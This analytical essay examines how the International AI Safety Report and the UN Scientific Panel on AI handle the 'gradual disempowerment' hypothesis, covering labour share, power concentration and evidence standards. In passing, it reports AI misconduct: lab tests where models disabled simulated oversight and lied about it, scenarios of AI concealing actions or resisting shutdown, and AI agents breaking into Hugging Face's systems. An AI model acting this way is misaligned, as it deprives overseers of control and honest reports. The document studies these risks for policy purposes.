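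Industries have exploited this kind of uncertainty before. Companies facing regulation over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change paid for biased research and insisted that it was too early to act. Casper and colleagues print three quotations that are hard to tell apart with the subject removed. They come from a doctor's testimony on tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress about the Californian AI bill. Casper and colleagues also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regret the company's campaign and called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

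Gradual disempowerment is unprecedented and hard to measure, so it is the sort of harm this bias would hide. An assessment body that can only review existing research will have the same bias, however careful its writers are.

There is a reasonable case for requiring strong evidence before acting. The policies that might prevent gradual disempowerment, such as heavy taxes on AI labour or rules that reserve jobs for people, would be expensive and could do harm if the diagnosis were wrong. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues objected that five of the 17, including a vice president at Meta, had commercial affiliations that the article did not disclose. Those affiliations do not weaken the argument about the expense and possible harm of such policies.

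The two camps have since moved closer together. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora, Chayes and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include all 17 of the earlier ones, argues that policy should help to produce evidence as well as follow it. It lists large-scale labour-market effects among the risks with only partial evidence, and suggests that governments treat expert disagreement about such risks as a reason to find out more. Casper and colleagues want much the same. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it, for example by making them register large models or report incidents. They think a lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce information and cost little.

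This weakens the objection to assessment bodies. Casper and colleagues recommend 15 measures, the first of which is to set up institutes that research AI risks, and Stephen Casper helped write the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report. Their criticism is aimed at governments that treat uncertainty as permission to do nothing.

The measures that Casper and colleagues recommend are less useful against gradual disempowerment than against other dangers. Most would make AI developers document their most advanced models, whereas people would lose influence mainly through the decisions of ordinary employers and ministries that use AI. The most relevant measure would require developers to monitor how people use their systems and what effects this has. When Casper and colleagues compared six countries and the European Union in February 2025, only the EU required such monitoring.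 The policies that might slow gradual disempowerment are substantive restrictions rather than documentation requirements, so by the researchers' own reasoning, limited evidence could still justify delaying them.

### Power and inaction

Better evidence might make little difference if the people who could act on it benefit from the status quo. This objection is especially strong for gradual disempowerment, which is partly a claim about power. If companies profit from replacing workers and governments collect the taxes, evidence that the public is losing influence gives neither a new reason to stop. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN Panel, came close to conceding this when the preliminary report appeared. She warned that the forces driving AI "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

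Some critics think the Panel makes matters worse by describing companies' decisions as properties of machines. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares official definitions of AI since 2019, starting with one from the OECD, and finds that they gradually obscured the role of designers and developers, a trend the Panel's definition continues. Salvaggio acknowledges that the Panel's report also blames harm on "design and deployment decisions", but thinks the definition undermines that statement and will affect the policies that governments base on the report.

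Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, made a similar complaint about the Panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident. They thought the brief treated the break-in mainly as a failure to align a model with its makers' intentions, when the real failure was one of corporate oversight. They argued that the Panel's abstract discussion of loss of control drew attention away from corporate liability, which courts already know how to apply. Such a panel could fail to prompt action, and could also become a substitute for it. Casper and colleagues begin their paper with a line from the film *Don't Look Up*, in which an American president learns that a comet is heading for Earth and decides to "sit tight and assess".

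Those who benefit from AI may also influence the assessment itself. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleged that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe liked the idea of an IPCC-like body that would compare many independent risk models and give governments a single account. But they noted that governments had pressed the IPCC towards cautious estimates. Jackson and colleagues add that a similar body for AI would face similar pressure, because developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems. They regard protecting the body from that pressure, while keeping the legitimacy of broad participation, as at least as much a political problem as a technical one.

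Commercial pressure might distort assessments of slow harms in more than one direction. A company that wants to sell AI to employers has reason to exaggerate how much human work its products can replace, while insisting that displaced workers will find something better to do. An assessment that relied on company statements could therefore overestimate the pace of change and underestimate the harm.

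Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, offers a more hopeful view in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Oweke cites climate change and biodiversity as cases where scientifically credible and politically legitimate assessments helped spur collective action. Oweke adds that institutions lose their authority when they lose that balance. The Global Observatory claims only that technical consensus is a "necessary prerequisite" for any global commitment on AI. Even that may be too strong, since governments sometimes sign agreements while experts still disagree, but agreement on the facts would presumably make a commitment easier.

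The critics are right that a report cannot move anyone who is determined to ignore it, though few supporters ever claimed that it could. A report can still help people who want to act but lack evidence, such as a trade union in a wage dispute or a finance ministry worried about its revenue. The alternatives also need facts. Liability suits the Hugging Face break-in, where there was a company to blame and a victim to compensate, much better than it suits gradual disempowerment. An insurer that replaces half its clerks with software usually breaks no law, and a clerk who cannot find another job has nobody obvious to sue. Somebody would first have to show that thousands of lawful decisions added up to a harm, which is work an assessment body could do.

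The objection that governments might use a panel as a substitute for action is harder to dismiss. Its force depends on what they would have done without one, which is probably very little for a harm that most of them have never discussed. The danger would increase if governments later came under pressure to act and could cite the next report as a reason to wait.

### The US government's objection

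The United States objects to the UN Panel on principle. When the General Assembly voted on the members in February 2026, the American representative asked for a recorded vote and, "with sovereignty in mind", registered a "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted". The UN press release *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the representative urged the UN to keep to its "core missions" of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance, and not to "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine "economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, also quoted the representative as saying in the speech that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate."

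Other American officials repeated the argument later in the year. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a summit in Washington that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not primarily through restriction. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) found the American position unchanged in September, while China did not oppose international oversight within the UN.

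A sympathetic version of the objection might be that a country with many of the leading AI companies has more to lose from bad rules than most of the countries that would vote on them. The Panel cannot write rules, but its yearly report goes to a UN dialogue on governance, and many of its supporters hope that rules will follow. A government that opposes global rules therefore has some reason to oppose the Panel too.

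United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* gives the most direct reply, which is that the Panel informs governance without directly prescribing policy. Spain told the Assembly that AI creates an interdependence "that demands governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries in the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. Some countries welcomed the Panel but had conditions or reservations. Britain wanted it to publish its rules for using evidence and handling disagreement. Ukraine, which abstained, saw a possible conflict of interest in the Russian nominee, who helped manage a state-owned bank.

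The American argument does not fully explain American behaviour. The same administration had joined the consensus on the founding resolution six months earlier. The United States is also absent from the advisory panel of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the UN does not run, so its reluctance may extend to international assessment of AI in general. If a technology's importance to economic competition put it off limits, the UN could hardly commission scientific reviews of energy, medicine or farming either.

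The objection is more persuasive as a prediction. AEI pointed out that the UN cannot enforce its resolutions on AI and depends heavily on American money, and that those resolutions would be "effectively impotent" if the United States or China pulled back. The American refusal is a particular problem for a slow structural risk. A government that declines to join a shared assessment because it believes AI will decide strategic competition is responding to much the same competitive pressure that, according to Kulveit and colleagues, leads companies to replace people. If they are right, which the refusal does not show, the countries under the most pressure may also be the least willing to take part.

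### Doubts about gradual disempowerment itself

These objections all concern the bodies, not whether gradual disempowerment is worth their time. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a paper from the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that gradual scenarios are implausible as they stand. The paper examines the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Both accounts describe feedback that makes matters worse, such as companies using their profits to buy political influence. Jedlička argues that they leave out feedback that would slow the process, because they assume the public never organises or fights back.

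History gives some reason to expect resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The Writers Guild of America included rules on AI among its demands in a 2023 strike. Jedlička thinks workers displaced by AI may be better able to organise than earlier workers were, because many of them are highly skilled professionals. People whose incomes depend on AI would oppose them, which could lead to open political conflict. Jedlička also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, since the European Union, the United States and China have very different institutions. The EU's protections for workers might absorb a shock that would be much more damaging elsewhere.

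Jedlička calls one possible result a "social singularity", a sudden change in society caused by people expecting very advanced AI. It might happen before the technology arrives. People who believe the warnings could force governments to restrict AI, and the predictions would then fail because people had taken them seriously.

This is a useful correction, since *Gradual Disempowerment* says fairly little about revolt. But the historical examples are weaker than they first appear. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' effect was often short-lived. Strikes work largely because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. They also assume that security forces equipped with AI could contain an uprising. Professionals could therefore win lasting protections if they organise while companies still need them, but might achieve very little ten years after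 losing their jobs. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario "for an extended period" before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

An assessment body that accepted this critique would still have good reason to cover the subject, but it would need to include protest and differences between countries. Its work might even contribute to the resistance that Jedlička expects, since people are unlikely to organise against a change that nobody has described to them.

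The better argument for leaving gradual disempowerment out is that nobody can yet say how likely it is. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, call it meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". The same reasoning applies to a society that no longer needs human work. The MIT database lists 1,600 risks, so a panel has to leave most of them out, and it could reasonably choose those with better evidence. Not every omission is therefore a failure. But an assessment body is also supposed to tell governments what experts dispute and do not know, and a paragraph on a disputed hypothesis would take little space. A panel that has considered the hypothesis and found it too speculative can say so and give its reasons, so that readers would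 at least know it had not been overlooked.

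## What the International AI Safety Report says about gradual disempowerment

Three editions of the Report appeared between May 2024 and February 2026. Only the last could take account of *Gradual Disempowerment*, because work on the first full *International AI Safety Report* ended the month before that paper came out. The earlier editions still discuss several parts of the argument, including the pressure to hand decisions to machines, a possible collapse in wages and the growing power of a few companies. The chapters on capabilities and risks in the 2026 edition cite the paper once, in a four-sentence passage that describes the possibilities it raises as "highly speculative".

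### Passive loss of control before 2026

The closest idea to gradual disempowerment in the Report is passive loss of control. The interim report did not yet use that term, and used "loss of control" to mean that society could no longer "meaningfully constrain" advanced AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision. It said this could have social as well as technical causes. Economic pressure might favour automation even where the consequences were bad, and people who relied too heavily on AI agents would find them harder to oversee. The interim report also mentioned that governments, armed forces and courts might use agents to make decisions, which would raise concerns about AI's influence on matters that affect everyone.

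The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* introduced the term "passive loss of control" and described two ways it could happen. People might delegate important decisions to AI systems whose decision-making is too fast, complex or opaque for anyone to oversee properly. Or people might be able to oversee the systems but stop doing so because they trust them and no rule requires a check. The report cited research on automation bias, the habit of going along with whatever an automated system recommends. It added that competition might lead companies or governments to delegate more than they otherwise would. In active loss of control, by contrast, AI systems undermine human control, for example by concealing what they are doing or making themselves difficult to shut down.

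The International AI Safety Report devoted the rest of the section to active scenarios because researchers discuss them more often. At the end, it listed the main gaps in the evidence and said that passive scenarios had received "particularly limited study". It also noted that researchers had described the routes from either kind of loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes".

Passive loss of control is also narrower than gradual disempowerment. It concerns whether anyone supervises AI systems, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether companies and governments still need people. For example, a bank could replace most of its staff with AI while its directors read every important decision the systems make and can reverse any of them. The bank would not have lost control of its AI, actively or passively, but its former employees would have lost their wages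 and whatever influence their work gave them over the bank. If most employers did the same, the public could lose much of its influence while every AI system remained under somebody's control. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defined loss of control as a situation where AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control", which excludes this outcome.

### Wages and power in the first two editions

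The Report discusses wages and corporate power under the heading of systemic risks. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defines these as broader social risks that come from the deployment of AI and go beyond the capabilities of individual models, which is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structural risk. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for models that have a high impact on society.) The interim report and the first full edition each had six sections on systemic risks, covering labour markets, the global divide in AI research, market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy, and copyright.

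The interim report came closest to discussing the political side of gradual disempowerment in its section on market concentration. Developing a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, which kept most newcomers out. Larger models also tended to perform better and attract more users, whose data could improve the models further. The report warned that this could lead to "greater centralisation of decision-making in a few companies than ever before", and that a few companies or governments could use AI for manipulation and control. The section also covered a separate risk, that banks or public services relying on the same model could all fail at once.

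The first full edition, the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, kept this section. Its discussion of loss of control even referred to it as an example of how AI might cause a catastrophe while people still controlled the systems. This is one of the few places where the report acknowledged that obedient AI could be dangerous on a large scale without a criminal or terrorist using it.

Both editions also described an extreme outcome for workers. Bengio summarised research on scenarios in which AI does virtually all knowledge work more cheaply than people can, wages collapse across many sectors and far fewer people have jobs. Some demand for human work might survive because customers preferred it or for ethical reasons. Bengio reported that economists considered such scenarios "relatively fringe". The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* used a slightly less dismissive term,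 "controversial", for the possibility that automation would largely eliminate available work.

Both editions reported that labour's share of income had fallen by roughly six percentage points worldwide between 1980 and 2022. Kulveit and colleagues emphasised how stable the share had been in the United States, so the global figure is a useful supplement. But it is weak evidence about the effects of general-purpose AI, which hardly existed for most of that period. Bengio thought that further automation could continue the trend, benefiting the roughly 10% of earners who receive most of the income from capital. This passage and its equivalent in the January 2025 edition are about inequality. Neither discusses how a government might treat its citizens if most of its revenue came from a few owners of capital instead of from people's work.

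### What the 2026 edition left out

The February 2026 International AI Safety Report reduced the six systemic risks to two: labour markets and, in a new section, human autonomy. This was part of narrowing its scope to "emerging risks". In the foreword, Bengio explained that the decision followed extensive consultation and that rigorous analysis could be especially valuable where uncertainty is so high. The report supported the narrower scope by citing the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments treated safety risks at the frontier separately from AI's broader effects on society.

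| Topic | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Section | Section, mostly on active scenarios | Section, on active scenarios only |
| Labour markets | Section | Section | Section |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | Section | Section | No section |
| Global AI divide | Section | Section | No section |
| Bias, environment, privacy, copyright | A section each | A section each | No sections |
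| Human autonomy | No section | No section | Section |

In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues give examples of what they dropped, but they do not mention market concentration or the global divide, which also lost their sections. Of the six losses, market concentration was the most important for gradual disempowerment because its section discussed who would hold power.

In a foreword to the report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for electronics and information technology, wrote that the edition covers "wider impacts on labour markets, human autonomy and concentration of power". The table of contents lists sections on labour markets and human autonomy, but none on concentration of power. Vaishnaw may have been thinking of remarks in other chapters.

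Gradual disempowerment only partly fits the idea of emerging risks. The hypothesis depends on AI becoming better than people at nearly all cognitive work, which is a question about frontier AI. But people would lose influence mainly as AI spread through the economy, and an employer who wants to replace a clerk doesn't need the best model. Much the same is true of AI's effects on wages, which Bengio and colleagues kept in scope. Their stated reasons for the new scope do not explain why effects on wages count as emerging while effects on the distribution of power do not.

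### Three sections on parts of the argument

The January 2025 edition covered passive loss of control in a paragraph and part of a diagram. The 2026 edition covers it in a footnote, where Bengio and colleagues state that their section on loss of control is about active scenarios only. They describe passive scenarios as ones in which "the broad adoption of AI systems undermines human control" because people rely on AI too much for decisions or for "other important societal functions". This description is closer to gradual disempowerment than the earlier one because it refers to widespread adoption and the functions of society, not only to the supervision of particular systems. The footnote adds that the section on human autonomy partly discusses similar scenarios.

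In this section, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people could lose control slowly, writing that the scenarios differ in severity and in "how quickly they manifest". They cite six works for this, including Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AI over humans, a RAND Corporation study of how to prepare for loss-of-control emergencies, a paper by Charlotte Stix and others on how to govern the AI systems that companies use internally, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's paper on accumulating harms. *Gradual Disempowerment* is not among the six, although it is about this kind of slow change. The Report numbers its references in order of first appearance, and the paper is number 871, so its first citation comes at the very end of the chapter on risks.

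The labour section comes close to one of the main premises of gradual disempowerment. Bengio and colleagues report that economists disagree about the future partly because they disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly all economically valuable tasks more cheaply than people, which could considerably reduce wages and employment. That idea was fringe in 2024 and controversial in January 2025, but is now one side of an open disagreement, presented alongside studies of current employment that found mixed effects. Bengio and colleagues add that competition to automate could intensify as computing power grows and AI becomes cheaper to run, and that earnings may shift from workers to shareholders of companies that develop or use AI.

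Bengio and colleagues do not connect any of this to political influence. After the sentence about shareholders, they turn to inequality between rich and poor countries and do not return to the six-point fall in labour's share of income. They discuss governments only as institutions that can respond to the problem by steering AI development towards tools that complement workers, tracking employment and wages, and adjusting their policies. Kulveit and colleagues would expect governments to have less reason to do these things as taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages. In the labour section, Bengio and colleagues assume that governments will keep caring about workers, which is one of the assumptions Kulveit and colleagues question.

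Bengio and colleagues define human autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, meaning that a person can set goals that reflect their own values and act on them. This requires authenticity, which means the values are the person's own and don't come from manipulation, and agency, which is the ability and freedom to act on a choice. Both depend on competence, such as the ability to understand a situation and plan. Agency in this sense could include political and economic freedom, and a person with no bargaining power has less of that freedom.

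The section is mostly about psychology. It covers people who lose skills because they rely on AI, people who fail to notice its mistakes, and people who become emotionally dependent on chatbots. A separate box covers companion chatbots. Bengio and colleagues address a more social concern in a short passage on how errors and flattery in AI output could distort people's beliefs. They also briefly mention that AI can affect the decisions institutions make about people. Of the three subjects Ciarán Seoighe asked for in the 2024 dissent, the section includes some material on the information ecosystem and education, but the report still has no section on democratic processes.

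The remedies that Bengio and colleagues discuss are also aimed at individuals. Schools could teach students to use AI well, and employers could hold staff more accountable for their decisions or run "reliance drills" to test whether staff depend on AI too much. They note that people often delegate work to AI because it is convenient and may not want anyone to stop them. But even if everyone welcomed these remedies, they would do little about gradual disempowerment. An accountant who passed every drill could still lose the job to a cheaper AI system, and a voter who thought clearly and ignored chatbots could still live under a government that no longer needed the voter's taxes or labour.

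### The passage that cites Kulveit and colleagues

The citation comes near the end of the autonomy section, in a paragraph on gaps in the evidence. Bengio and colleagues write that little is known about what would happen to society if many individuals lost autonomy. They cite Kulveit and colleagues for the argument that poorer decision-making skills could leave people less able to oversee AI in critical sectors, "potentially weakening institutional accountability over time". They cite Kasirzadeh for the idea that effects on individuals could accumulate across "interconnected economic, political, and social systems" and eventually cross thresholds beyond which they affect society as a whole. They call these possibilities highly speculative and say researchers lack methods to detect or measure such effects.

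This is an odd summary of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit and colleagues do expect human skills to decline, but their main mechanism is that institutions that no longer depend on people stop serving them, which could happen even to a population with excellent judgement. Bengio and colleagues start from individuals who think less well and work up to less accountable institutions, whereas Kulveit and colleagues start from the institutions and their incentives.

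The difference affects which evidence seems relevant. If the danger begins with declining skills, researchers should study how people perform after months of using AI. If it begins with institutions needing people less, they should study payrolls, tax revenue and how governments treat citizens who do little paid work and pay little tax. A reader who knew the hypothesis only from Bengio and colleagues would look for evidence mainly in psychology, and might reasonably conclude that the danger was remote if people's skills held up.

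### Whether "highly speculative" was fair

There is a good case that the Report's caution about gradual disempowerment was justified. Kulveit and colleagues concede that what they describe has no precedent. The Report's mandate is to summarise existing research, and in January 2025 Bengio and colleagues had found very little on passive loss of control. A year later, one influential paper had done little to change that. They were also right that nobody could measure the thresholds in question. Presenting the hypothesis with more confidence would have meant going beyond the evidence, and critics could then have used that against the rest of the Report.

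Active loss of control was also hypothetical, but researchers had experiments on it to discuss. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about doing so. They also cite measurements showing that the length of the tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Five months after the edition appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which makes the decision to devote a section to active scenarios look well judged.

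The writers also knew the argument well, since they included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, and Kasirzadeh. The edition does not attribute passages to particular writers, so we can't infer that these three approved of the paragraph. They may have thought the description fair, been reluctant to promote their own work, or argued for more space and lost. But their presence makes it very unlikely that the brief treatment was due to ignorance.

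Still, the standard seems uneven. Active loss of control gets eight pages, partly because Bengio and colleagues consider it "a risk with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". The same description fits gradual disempowerment. They also narrowed the Report partly because they thought careful analysis was most valuable where least was known. By that reasoning, they should have given more analysis to a speculative hypothesis with severe consequences, even if they had concluded it was probably wrong.

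Indirect evidence is available even without experiments. Economists and political scientists have studied states that depend on oil revenue, corporate lobbying, and the connection between taxation and representation. None of this research is about AI, but it bears on whether institutions neglect people they do not need. Bengio and colleagues could have summarised it, much as they used older studies of automation in aviation to discuss how people might rely on AI. They could have drawn on the expertise of Daron Acemoglu, one of their senior advisers and an economist well known for work on how political institutions and economic power affect each other.

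A more serious criticism is that the International AI Safety Report discusses the parts of the argument separately and does not connect them. The labour section covers competition to replace workers, the section on loss of control covers competition to deploy AI with too few safeguards, and a chapter on managing risk covers the trade-off between speed and safety. Manipulation appears under malicious use, and over-reliance appears under autonomy. Kulveit and colleagues' central claim is that problems like these reinforce one another, so people cannot use a healthy institution to repair a failing one. Discussing each problem separately makes it possible to propose a remedy for each without asking whether the institution meant to supply it is weakening for the same reasons.

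This was probably not deliberate. A long report by more than 30 people needs separate sections, and specialists can review a section on wages more easily than one on society as a whole. Bengio and colleagues also took their main categories of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks from the interim report, which predates the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. The sentence about interconnected systems shows that somebody saw the problem. But it comes at the end of a section about individual psychology and starts from individual autonomy, so it does little to connect the chapters.

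Bengio and colleagues were therefore fair to call it "highly speculative" that effects on individuals might add up to a social crisis. But they were not assessing gradual disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues presented it. The 2026 edition contains no judgement on whether companies and governments would go on serving people whose work they no longer needed. Governments that rely on the Report could easily take the phrase as a verdict on the whole hypothesis, when Bengio and colleagues had considered only a small part of it.

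The report could have treated gradual disempowerment better in a box as short as the one on AI companions. The box could have stated the claim, separated the parts with some evidence from those with none, and explained what findings would make the experts more or less concerned. Key Updates, published between full editions, could also cover a single hypothesis, although the first two covered other subjects.

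The International AI Safety Report left AI's broader effects to other assessments, including that of the UN Panel, which had not yet held its first meeting. The effects it listed were those on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so it did not explicitly leave those assessments the question of who would hold power.

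## What the UN Scientific Panel says about gradual disempowerment

The mandate of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI suits gradual disempowerment better than the narrowed scope of the International AI Safety Report does. The General Assembly asked for an assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, so the Panel can write about wages or elections without first showing that they are "emerging risks". The Panel's *Preliminary Report* of 1 July 2026 has separate sections on the economy, democracy and culture, which are roughly the three systems that Kulveit and colleagues analyse. But the report never uses the term "gradual disempowerment", and their paper is not among its 386 references.

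The Panel does not cite Kasirzadeh's paper on accumulating harms either, or the essay in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe described structural risk. The closest work it cites includes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh of what happens to wages as machines take over more and more tasks. Kulveit and colleagues based a diagram on the same model. The Panel also cites Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher and Panel member, on "technofascism" and Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, on "technofeudalism". Both citations support a single clause on the risk of authoritarianism when a few firms hold most of the computing power and data.

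At least some members must have known of the hypothesis, since Bengio co-chairs the Panel and the Panel repeatedly cites the 2026 edition of the Report, which contains the passage on gradual disempowerment. Readers cannot tell from the omission whether the members discussed the hypothesis and set it aside or never got to it. The Panel had about three months, and it wrote that it did not aim to cover every risk, only "some of the most pressing ones", which makes slow harms less likely to be included.

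### Who controls AI

The Panel's firmest evidence on power is about the AI industry. At several steps in the supply chain, one company has 80% or more of the world market: ASML for the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC for making the chips and NVIDIA for designing them. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91% of the total. As a result, the Panel writes, many decisions about safeguards and access "sit inside private firms". The 2026 Report dropped its section on market concentration, and the Panel's evidence fills part of that gap.

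The Panel is also more willing to draw political conclusions. It warns of regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the officials meant to oversee them. It adds in its summary that concentration "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability".

Kulveit and colleagues share this worry about a few people gaining power over the rest, but they think the debate has neglected the possibility that people hand much of their power to AI systems, so that no group of people holds it. Breaking up the largest AI companies would reduce the concentration of power but wouldn't stop employers from replacing workers with AI, and might speed up that replacement if smaller companies competed harder to sell cheap AI.

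The Panel points out that a country can also lose "practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit" if it relies on foreign models, cloud services and data, even if it has plenty of AI. Its suppliers of computing power could threaten to cut it off. The Panel suggests investing in local data centres and talent, making more use of models that a country can download and run itself, and forming coalitions to share the cost.

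Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with people, whose interests can differ from their government's. A government that followed all of the Panel's suggestions and had its own models, data centres and excellent engineers would have closed the AI divide as the Panel describes it. But it could also run its tax office, courts and police with far fewer citizens than before, so its people might have less influence over it.

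### Work, profits and taxes

The Panel regards distribution as the main unresolved question in the economics of AI. It warns in its summary that, without investment in skills and labour-market institutions, AI could displace workers and shift wealth "from labour to capital". The forecasts it mentions differ enormously, and they include one scenario of full automation in which labour's share of income falls towards zero.

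The Panel is generally more hopeful than Kulveit and colleagues. It recommends thinking about tasks, new kinds of work and the quality of jobs "rather than simple displacement", since roughly 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs that did not exist in 1940. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that AI will leave people new work to move into. The Panel concedes that new work may not be good or widely available, but it does not discuss what would happen if AI could also do the new jobs.

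The Panel also emphasizes institutions. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different effects in different institutional settings. That may be right, and it would support Jedlička's doubt that every country would follow the same path. But the American figure covers only young people in certain occupations, so part of the difference may come from whom the researchers counted. The comparison is also reassuring only if institutions keep working well, which Kulveit and colleagues question.

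The Panel finds little reassurance in the small effects seen so far. Firms adopting a general-purpose technology have to invest in skills, data and new ways of working before their output rises. Electricity reached factories decades before it made them clearly more productive. Weak effects today therefore "do not rule out large future ones". This delay could make gradual disempowerment hard to detect early, because labour's share of income could hold steady for years and then fall.

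The Panel comes closest to the hypothesis when it discusses taxes. It notes that a shift of production from labour to capital could cause fiscal problems in countries that rely on taxing labour. It lists "what happens to labour-income tax systems if gains shift to capital" among the mechanisms that may deserve deeper study.

The Panel seems to worry that governments will run short of money. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a government that gets plenty of money from taxing AI profits and so no longer needs its citizens to be productive. A tax on AI companies could therefore solve the Panel's problem while creating the conditions that Kulveit and colleagues fear. They also argue that when people live on redistributed money instead of wages, the government no longer depends on them for funding and gains economic power over them. They call this a shifted burden, meaning that people would protect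 themselves from the economy by relying more on the state while the state was under pressure to need them less.

Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), an otherwise favourable review, also lists labour, income distribution and social security among the issues the Panel did not cover much. It notes that AI may change workers' bargaining power, and predicts that every country will sooner or later have to decide how to adjust its tax and welfare systems.

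The Panel makes one brief remark about how workers might react. It says the occupations most exposed to AI are unusually skilled and well paid, which "may invert the politics of automation". Presumably this means that the workers who lose out would have more political influence than displaced factory workers did. The Panel also lists AI becoming "deeply embedded as an economic actor" among possible long-term developments. Kulveit and colleagues spend much of their paper on what that could mean for people, but the Panel does not return to it in its section on the economy.

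### Shared reality and democracy

The Panel uses its strongest language about information and politics. It calls the concentration of power, the erosion of people's ability to tell truth from falsehood, and the fragmentation of shared reality "foundational threats to democratic society".

The Panel uses the term epistemic erosion for the gradual weakening of a society's ability to tell true from false. Convincing fakes also help liars, because a politician caught on a genuine recording can claim it was made with AI. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. Anyone who can generate thousands of plausible comments can also make an unpopular idea look popular, which the Panel calls synthetic consensus.

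Much of the evidence comes from experiments on persuasion. Researchers found that extra training after the initial stage could make a language model up to 51% more persuasive, and that the choice of instructions could add a further 27%. Raters judged 15% to 40% of the claims from such optimised models likely to be misinformation, yet the false claims persuaded people as well as the true ones. In the laboratory, one model moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. These effects on individual opinions are large, but laboratory experiments cannot measure how years of such conversations would affect a society.

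In Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture, ideas and customs have always depended on people to survive, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This put a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. If AI systems also create, pass on and select ideas, a harmful ideology could spread even while its human followers did badly, and without anyone deceiving anyone.

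The Panel's section on culture is mainly about whose culture AI reflects. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and AI models work well in only a small fraction of them. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Even if companies solved this serious problem by building excellent models in every language, machines might still take over much of the writing, teaching and companionship through which people pass on a culture. The Panel reports that at least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, but it treats this mostly as a matter of safety and emotional dependence.

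### Links between the economy, the state and culture

Kulveit and colleagues describe six ways the economy, the state and culture influence one another, because their argument depends on trouble in one system spreading to the others. The Panel covers most of these links to some extent.

| Link | Example from Kulveit and colleagues | Treatment by the Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Economy to state | Companies lobby politicians | Draws it for regulatory capture; leaves out the effect of needing workers' taxes less |
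| Economy to culture | Companies advertise and own media platforms | Draws it: systems built to hold attention amplify polarising content |
| State to economy | Governments set taxes and property law | Draws it in part: governments can protect workers, but might also stop doing so |
| State to culture | Governments restrict expression and set curricula | Draws it: control of the media can influence what language models write |
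| Culture to state | Public opinion affects elections | Draws it: deepfakes and AI persuasion can mislead voters |
| Culture to economy | Values affect what people buy and where they work | Almost leaves it out, apart from AI that makes products look popular |

The state's influence on culture is one of the better documented links. In a study across 37 countries, language models rated those with tighter media control more favourably. The Panel suggests that state-controlled media may have this effect through the models' training data.

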